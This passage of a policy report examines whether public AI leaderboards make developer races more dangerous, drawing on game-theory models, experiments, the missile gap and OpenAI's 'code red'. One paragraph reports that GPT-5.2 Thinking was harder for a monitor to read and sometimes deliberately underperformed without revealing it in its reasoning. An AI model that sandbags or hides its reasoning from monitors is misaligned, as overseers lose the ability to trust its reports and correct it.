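- private information: *x*/(1 + *e*), where *x* is the winner's capability
- public information: *Δ*/*e*

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of them. The formula for no information comes from finding the level of safety at which a small cut would neither help nor hurt a team. If both teams choose *s*, a team that lowers its own safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *seε*/*µ*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now less safe. The two effects cancel when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

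Averaging over all the capabilities that the two teams might have gives the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest in every row, but it assumes that teams don't know their own capability, and a developer that tests its own models has a fairly good idea of it. For judging public rankings, the more realistic comparison is between private and public information, and which of the two is safer depends on the row.

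For example, let *e* be 0.5 and *µ* be 1, and suppose the leader has a capability of 0.90. With private information, it chooses safety of 0.6 whatever its rival's capability, because it knows only that it is probably ahead. If an accurate ranking then reveals that the rival is close behind, at 0.85, the lead is only 0.05 and the leader's safety drops to 0.1. If the ranking instead reveals that the rival is far behind, at 0.30, the lead is 0.60 and the leader can be completely safe.

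Which effect is larger on average depends on how often races are close. When *µ* is high, differences in capability matter more than differences in caution. With private information, the winner is then reckless only if both teams have low capability, and the chance of this falls roughly as 1/*µ*² for large *µ*. With public information, the winner is reckless only if the teams are close in capability, and the chance of this falls more slowly, roughly as 1/*µ*. Public information is therefore more dangerous once *µ* is high enough.

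### How luck changes the result

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their version, Team *i* beats Team *j* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*(*i*) − *k*(*j*)))),

where *k* is a team's capability minus its safety. This is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for ratings. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead turns into a win. If *m* is 6, a lead in score of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. If *m* is 60, the same lead gives a chance of more than 99%.

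Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes a race safer. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. In less decisive races, two teams that know they are close have less reason to cut corners, since luck may decide the outcome. With private information, the danger comes largely from weak teams that gamble because they suspect they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck becomes more important.

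Even in very decisive races, public information is not always much worse. With the values from that example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which assume no luck, give a chance of disaster just under 50% with either kind of information.

Judged by benchmarks, the race between AI developers is not very decisive. Models have typically held first place on the ECI for about seven weeks, and their developers have kept competing after losing it. If winning means only a brief spell in first place, public rankings should do little harm and might help. But a developer may believe that whoever first automates AI research will gain a permanent advantage. It would then see the race as highly decisive near that point, and a ranking that showed a close contest could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise risk for this reason.

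Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races, including the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built more of their own. In the model, a team that knows from public information that it is far behind should compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American response to secrecy, since the United States could not see the true gap and thought its own position was weak. This explanation is plausible, but they chose the cases to fit the model's categories, so the cases do not test it.

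The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by letting the loser's tests be dangerous too, as they would be if several laboratories ran risky systems before anyone had won. Safety then falls regardless of what the teams know, because each team bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

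In the models described so far, a bigger lead makes the leader safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), it can make the leader less safe. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, and in each period they can use it or wait. Using the most powerful version they can build is risky because they have had little time to understand it, while using an older, weaker version is safer. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

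Suppose the leader is at level two and the follower at level one. The follower can use only the level-one version, which is new to it and dangerous. If the follower reaches level two, it can use the level-one version much more safely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the risk of disaster falls from 11% to 1% per attempt.

The follower's behaviour depends on how hostile the states are and how well the weaker version works. If enmity is high and the weaker version has a fair chance of success, the follower gambles on it while still behind, so risk is higher with a gap than with a tie. If enmity is moderate or the weaker version rarely works, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a tie is riskier. If enmity and the chance of success are both low enough, neither state uses the technology until it is safe.

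This differs from the *Δ*/*e* result because Stafford and colleagues let research reduce the danger over time, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team makes one choice about safety and the technology never becomes any safer. If research can reduce the danger, two states that are level can each hope to win later with a safer version, but a follower may fear that it will have lost by then. Stafford and colleagues' results also describe the least dangerous of the possible equilibria, so real states that failed to coordinate could do worse.

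In this model, each state always sees the other's level, so what they know does not vary. The model still shows that an accurate report of a large gap may not be reassuring. A hostile government that learned its laboratories were eight months behind might deploy its system early if that system was usable. It would have less reason to try if it learned that it was far behind and had nothing that would work. Sharing technical knowledge could also help the follower catch up, whereas a ranking can reveal a dangerous gap but cannot close it.

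Beliefs about timing may matter as much as beliefs about position. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy the most successful strategies and don't react to the size of a lead. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that destroys their gains. If the final prize is close and very large, everyone would be better off with safe development when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe development spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety measures makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads and leaves all developers worse off. If the prize is far away, safe strategies usually prevail. A claim that transformative AI is about to arrive could therefore increase unsafe development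 even if every ranking were accurate.

### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

Rivals might also agree, openly or tacitly, to hold back. Whether this is possible depends on different information, namely how quickly each would notice the other breaking the agreement.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster is possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. The firms may be able to keep to the pace of safety research, because each knows that exceeding it would make the other start racing. But a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a period *L* before release, so a firm that cheats can develop at full speed for that long before its rival finds out. By then, it has a lead that it can keep.

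The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose future profits lose 20% of their value each year, and safety research advances at half the full speed of development. Suppose also that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, while its rival's lowers them at a rate of 90%. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant disaster rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months. At 6% a year, the maximum is less than two months. Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and at 50% or more they can sustain it at every lag. The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. When the danger is moderate, cutting the lag by a few months can make pacing possible.

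A public leaderboard does not shorten this lag, because it covers only released models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased systems. Even a shorter lag would not guarantee restraint, because their model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race, whatever the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. If firms see each other's decisions immediately and trust each other to act rationally, they stop at or before a definite point. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind for a long time before its rival responded.

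When each firm doubts that its rival is willing to stop, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, though a large one could help. In the paper's numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, but development is so dangerous that even this small chance can make stopping worthwhile. With time measured in years, if a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to detect on average, one possible outcome is that willing firms stop at once. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped when that proof would arrive sooner, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a willing rival to follow is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about seven months.

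### Would more accurate rankings calm a race?

In the simplest model, correcting a mistaken belief that both teams hold confidently usually improves safety. With *e* = 0.5 and a true lead of 0.3, accurate beliefs give safety of 0.6. If both teams believe the lead is 0.2, the leader wins with safety of 0.4. If both believe it is 0.4, the leader relaxes too much and the follower wins, also with safety of 0.4. Better measurement would prevent both errors, although the second result again depends on the follower neglecting safety when it expects to lose.

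Replacing acknowledged uncertainty with precise knowledge is riskier. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, two teams that know they are exactly level choose no safety at all, while two teams that know nothing about either one's capability choose complete safety. Many leaderboards would show a tie in both cases. Real developers know too much about their own models to match the second case, but the result is still a reason for rankings to publish uncertainty intervals and to avoid describing every unresolved comparison as an exact tie.

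Gaps between the leading American laboratories are small, and first place changes often. If the companies believe that a small lead could be decisive, more precise public rankings would be more likely to intensify the race than to calm it. If they expect first place to keep changing hands, the effect should be small or even helpful. Rankings may add more pressure through investors and officials, who may rely on them more than the companies do.

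The case that accurate beliefs about the lead would calm the race is stronger between the United States and China, where the existence of a lead is much more certain than its size. If the lead is large, convincing evidence of it could stop American developers from cutting corners to beat a rival that is not close. It could also prevent the dangerous combination of a relaxed leader and an overconfident follower. The main exception is the hostile follower described by Stafford and colleagues, which has a usable system and expects to lose if it waits.

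## Evidence on how people and states act when they think they are behind

Mathematical models include assumptions about how competitors respond to being ahead or behind. Experiments and history can show whether people actually respond that way, but few experiments measure anything like safety, and even fewer vary how accurately people know their position.

### The 2026 race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the closest experiment to an AI race. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was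 nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

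These rules gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe round brings only a 10% chance, and the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

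Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

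They added the 10% version later, after a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two. But the versions ran on different dates, and about 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, so the lower risk may not fully explain it.

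Fernández Domingos and Han's findings about position come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which they carried out after their predictions had failed. The clearest result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6 in the most detailed regressions, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

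Even this result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the game. The coefficient there is only 0.28, so some of the apparent imitation may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their regressions show associations and not the effect of one player's move on the next.

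The evidence on being ahead or behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with less Unsafe play. The coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048) in a regression that accounted for the player's first move, and −0.238 (p = 0.113) in one that did not. The first result barely passes the usual threshold, and it is one of many that they examined. The direction also depends on what the players did last. The table uses the coefficients from the first regression to show how one extra step of lead would change a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe:

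| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe with one more step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead. In a simpler regression that ignored how lead and previous choice combine, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play overall, but the association was not statistically significant.

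The rules may also have caused part of any effect of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every remaining round. In contrast, an accident can ruin an AI developer in second place whether or not it would have won.

After each round of the experiment, players saw both sides' true positions, latest choices, earnings and accumulated risk, so it did not test how people act when they are unsure who is ahead or wrongly believe they are behind. Every player had a rival, so the experiment also could not test whether competition itself made people less careful. A direct test of leaderboards would keep the same game but give some pairs their exact positions, others a range, and others no information about their rival.

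### Contests that changed what people knew

Other researchers have varied what people know about their rank, but most of them measured effort or financial risk.

Finance provides the best evidence that a ranking alone can change how much risk people take. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) asked 204 finance professionals to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight periods. After each period, some saw an anonymous table ranking them against five others. The ranking did not affect their pay, but those who saw it took more risk, and those near the bottom took the most. Paying people according to rank did not increase risk-taking further.

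The ranking had no such effect on 432 students. The study's final version, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), raised the number of professionals to 657 and again found that a ranking alone made trailing professionals, but not students, take more risk. This difference between the groups is a reason to be careful about applying results from online volunteers to AI executives, who may care much more about their position. In the study, though, the rankings were accurate and participants risked only their own earnings.

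Evidence from real competitions suggests that the size of a competitor's deficit affects how much risk they take. Genakos and Pagliero studied professional weightlifters in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so the risk they choose can be measured separately from how well they perform. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those in first place or far behind took less. This resembles the theoretical prediction that close races are the most dangerous, although a failed lift mostly harms the lifter's own result.

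Being narrowly behind does not reliably make people perform better. An influential study found that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time won more often than expected. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (2022) tested for this effect in basketball, rugby, American football and Australian football. The effect appeared only in men's professional basketball during the years the original study covered, and the combined data showed no significant effect.

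Public leaderboards can raise or lower effort. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, randomly hid the leaderboard in half of 44 student contests to make the best predictions from data. Contests with a visible leaderboard had more entries and higher top scores. Lemus and Marshall also modelled 57 large contests on the website Kaggle and estimated that leaderboards increased the number of entries by 21% on average. The increase was larger when the best competitors' scores varied more and the leader changed more often.

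Kaggle's public leaderboard is slightly noisy by design. It scores entries on one part of the test data, while scores on a hidden part determine the winner. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99, but in about a fifth of the contests the eventual winner was not in the top three on the final public leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall compared a noisy leaderboard with no leaderboard, but not with a more accurate one.

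In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) studied contests with a fixed end date in which each new attempt costs money. Their theory predicts that showing the standings can reduce the number of attempts, and their laboratory results largely agreed. One likely reason is that a competitor who sees a very good score may give up. A public ranking of AI models could have the same effect on a developer that is far behind, if it believes the gap is hard to close.

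*Deception and Incentives*, by Ederer and Fehr, comes closest to testing the effect of a false ranking. Two workers competed for a prize over two stages, and a manager who benefited from their effort could report the gap between them after the first stage. Workers who knew the report was true worked harder when the gap was small. Managers who were free to lie therefore had a reason to understate the gap, and many did.

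Workers discounted these reports, behaving as if the true gap was larger than the manager said. They were right to do so, because each extra point in a reported gap corresponded on average to about two extra points in the true one. Over time, average effort fell below the level with either truthful reports or no reports. So a company or official who repeatedly claims that a race is close may lose influence with people who know about the incentive to exaggerate. But the workers could learn from repeated reports, while a government facing a new technology may get very few chances to check past claims.

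Cheating is a closer parallel to cutting corners on safety, since both can involve breaking rules to gain an advantage. In an experiment on dishonesty, Villeval and her co-authors found that competition increased lying only if both competitors could lie. Continuous updates on the other person's reports increased lying when each person was paid separately, but not when they competed. This suggests that more information about a rival does not always lead to worse behaviour.

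### Games about an AI race

Simulation games resemble an AI race more closely but give researchers much less control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players formed four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and many of the others were training for such jobs.

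Each turn, the teams allocated research effort and chose up to two policy actions before seeing the other teams' choices. They could keep their research secret, and they often spied on each other. A team could therefore be wrong about who was ahead, just as a real developer can misjudge a rival's unreleased models. Some teams learned late in a game that a rival had stolen their work and caught up.

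Company teams often told governments that safety was important while giving it low priority themselves. Some ignored safety until just before they could build the most advanced AI. In almost every game, the organiser explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to prevent deployment.

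Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players paused development before the most advanced stage, and that this often led to better outcomes. But agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one side usually broke them.

The games show that well-informed people can talk about safety and still race, but they don't show how often real developers would do so. Players knew the game was about to end and did not have to live with the consequences. A dice roll helped decide whether an advanced system was safe. The organisers had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so some of the racing was built into the rules. The three people who ran the sessions had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

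No session gave teams different information about the same true lead, so it is impossible to separate the effect of believing that a rival was close from the effect of wanting to win.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is the best-known case of a state that wrongly believed it was falling behind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October a similar rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, with little direct evidence. Their joint estimates, now declassified, changed greatly:

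| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union had about four operational ICBM launchers in 1961. The August 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, but many people treated them as a forecast. The agencies also disagreed in ways that matched their interests. In 1960 the Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

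Better measurement eventually settled the question. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large missile deployments, but they had missed much of the country. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. More satellite photographs in 1961 led to the sharp cut in the September estimate. By then the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missile submarines and far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union.

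Several people and organisations gained from the claim of a missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, because a reputation for strength gave him leverage over the West. The Air Force and its suppliers could use the gap to argue for more missiles. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The historian Christopher Preble describes in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) how Kennedy tied it to a broader attack on President Eisenhower's tight budgets. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but did not want to reveal the secret photographs that supported his view.

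The fear of falling behind increased American weapons production. Eisenhower's government sped up its missile programmes and agreed to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy expanded the programmes again in March 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

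Correcting the estimate did not reverse this growth. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that in 1961 he knew the Soviet force was small but did not know how large the Soviet Union planned to make it. With better information about those plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. An accurate count of existing weapons was not enough, because the decision depended on a rival's future strength. Similarly, a ranking of released AI models does not show how strong a rival's future models will be.

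The episode is much better evidence about effort than about safety. The clearest safety failure was on the Soviet side, which really was behind. In October 1960 a new R-16 missile caught fire on its launch pad and killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, head of the missile forces. Workers were repairing the rocket while it was fueled, against safety rules, because their superiors wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The race with America added to the pressure, but the anniversary and the Soviet command system probably mattered too.

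### The German atomic bomb

The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb was better founded at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army began organising uranium research the next year. Germany had excellent physicists, and the Allies could not tell how much progress they were making. In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, but the Allies did not know that. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.

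A race that starts from fear of being behind can continue after the participants learn they are not behind. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left when he learned that Germany was not building one. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and a large organisation committed to finishing it.

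The project also provides a fairly clear example of a safety compromise. The scientists had planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Rather than wait, the physicist Arthur Compton let Enrico Fermi's team build it under a university stadium in the city, without asking the university's president. The reactor worked safely in December 1942, as Fermi's calculations had predicted. Despite the hurry, physicists on the project also studied that year whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it almost certainly could not.

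### What carries over to AI

In both cases people feared a rival they could not observe well, as AI laboratories do. But the missile gap was a mistake about who was ahead, while the main doubt about the American lead in AI is its size. A closer parallel to the missile gap would be a false belief that China had already overtaken the United States, or that its models were level with American ones when they were still many months behind.

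People also read a narrow claim as a broad one during the missile gap, as they do with claims about AI leadership. The forecasts concerned one type of weapon, but many Americans took them to mean that their country was losing its overall nuclear advantage.

Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but a photograph of a data centre gives at most a rough idea of how much computing power a company has, not how capable its newest model is. A government may therefore never get the kind of evidence that ended the argument about missiles in 1961.

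A state can also be careless when it is right about being behind. After 1945 the Soviet Union correctly believed it was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. In the rush to produce plutonium, the Mayak plant dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which people downstream used for drinking water. Accurate information would not have removed the pressure to rush, because the American lead was real.

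Fear of a rival can also lead to useful work. Worry about German bombers led Britain to start building a chain of radar stations in the 1930s, which helped it win the Battle of Britain in 1940. After Sputnik, the United States spent more on science education and sped up work on the spy satellites that later showed there was no missile gap. A government that thought it was behind in AI could similarly spend more on cyber defence, research or measuring its rivals' models, none of which requires a developer to cut safety tests.

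These cases cannot show how often believing one is behind reduces safety. The missile gap and the German bomb are famous partly because the fears proved wrong, so a list of such cases will make mistaken fears look more common than they are. There is also no way to check what American leaders would have done in 1961 if they had known Soviet plans all along, so even McNamara's account of what he would have done is only his own judgement, made six years later.

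## How AI companies and governments have reacted to rankings

The evidence on AI companies is less complete than the evidence on the missile gap. It comes mainly from leaked memos, anonymous staff and executives' public statements. Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model or why they stopped. In several cases, though, we can compare what people believed about a lead with what the measurements supported, and look for signs that safety work suffered.

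### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Artificial Analysis called it "the new leader in AI" in *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). The model scored three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the company's Intelligence Index and came first on five of the index's ten tests. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff that Google's progress could bring temporary "economic headwinds". Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, which meant putting more resources into ChatGPT and delaying other projects such as advertising.

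Altman wrote in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards like LM Arena (now Arena), according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Goldman reports that in the same memo he promised a new model that already beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. Altman therefore doesn't seem to have thought that OpenAI's laboratory was behind. He was probably more worried about what customers and investors would think.

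Google's lead was probably real, but it was small and brief. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.43 on the ECI and GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time, scores 150.48. If each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, as the leading models' intervals implied in September 2026, and the errors are independent, there is about an 86% chance that Google's model was better. At 14 points a year, the gap was equal to about two and a half months of progress. OpenAI closed it in 23 days with GPT-5.2, which scores 153.75, level with Gemini 3 Pro.

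OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 beat all existing models by a substantial margin on a wide range of tasks, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI hurried the release of GPT-5.2. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a Verge report that OpenAI had moved the launch up to December 9 from later in the month. The model came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn reports that OpenAI also said customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Both accounts could be true if the model was nearly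 ready before the memo and executives then chose an earlier date.

The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and that executives overruled them. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, points out that this could describe a reckless push or just a few dissenters on a team of 25. Asking for time to improve a model is also different from asking for more safety tests. The reviewer found no sign of recklessness, but doubted that OpenAI could give each model proper attention if it released a new one every month.

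OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports mostly reassuring safety results for GPT-5.2. The model matched or beat GPT-5.1 on most tests, with clear gains on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In samples of real traffic, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less than its predecessor. But the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was worse than GPT-5.1 Instant at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grading errors and released the model before fully understanding the rest, which it said it would investigate for future updates.

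In April 2026, more than four months after releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI added results to its report from tests of whether a monitor could detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and in some cases it deliberately underperformed without revealing this in its reasoning. OpenAI might have found this sooner with more time before the launch. However, the report cites a 2026 paper for some of the added tests, so their absence in December does not prove that OpenAI skipped them to save time.

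The code red may also have risked making models more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT by making more use of signals from users, which Tangermann warns could have this effect. Trying to top a ranking based on users' votes creates the same incentive to please users, even if the company spends just as long on testing. GPT-5.2's better scores on emotional reliance are evidence against that kind of harm, though they come from OpenAI's own tests.

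### Reports of shorter safety tests

The strongest reports of reduced testing concern two other periods at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

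OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at its annual developer conference. On Epoch AI's later scale, the new Gemini version scored 127.1 and OpenAI's existing GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6. OpenAI would therefore have been about level with Google even if it had tested GPT-4o for another month. The launch date makes more sense as an attempt to win attention than as a response to being measurably behind.

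*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

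OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened testing, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation could explain part of the cut, since a program can run in hours a test that used to take people weeks. It is a less convincing answer to the GPT-4 example, because testers sometimes need time to discover what to look for. The reports are good evidence that testing got shorter and reasonable evidence that some staff thought it got worse, but they include no example of harm that a longer test would have prevented.

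This time OpenAI had lost first place on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 25 March 2025, by 144.9 points to 142.7 on Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, and OpenAI regained the lead with o3 on 16 April. The timing is consistent with OpenAI rushing because it had fallen behind. But the newspaper's sources described a longer trend, and OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, when it was still ahead.

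Google, the leader that spring, also fell short on safety reporting. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before publishing a model card, a summary of a model's testing and limits. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. GPT-4.1's ECI score of 137.5, more than five points below o1's, supports that description. A late or missing report makes outside checks harder, but it doesn't show that the company did less testing.

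### Rankings, revenue and the pace of releases

If losing first place made OpenAI hurry, its releases should come faster when it is behind. The table uses Epoch AI's release dates and mid-2026 scores:

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since OpenAI's previous leading model | Company with the best released model just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 37 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | Google |
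| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | OpenAI, by 0.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | OpenAI |

OpenAI was behind when it released GPT-5.2 during the code red, four weeks after its previous model. GPT-5.4 followed its predecessor just as quickly when OpenAI was slightly ahead, so a four-week gap was not unique to the code red. Because the table includes only one release made while OpenAI was behind, it cannot rule out that rank affected how quickly OpenAI released models. A short gap between releases also does not necessarily mean that testing was short.

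Financial pressure is at least as plausible a cause. Goldman reports that in late 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* links the memo to falling ChatGPT traffic and concern about losing consumers to Google. Tangermann writes that OpenAI planned to spend well over a trillion dollars on infrastructure within five years. A company with commitments that large has reason to hurry even without public leaderboards, because it must pay for the computing power whether or not customers come.

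Rivalry can also cause alarm without any ranking. ChatGPT's popularity was enough to put Google under pressure, and Google declared its own code red after OpenAI launched the chatbot in November 2022, several months before Arena existed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that Google had held back its own chatbot because it still had many problems. Some of Google's products still had serious faults after it entered the market. Goldman notes that Google's AI summaries in search told users to eat glue and rocks.

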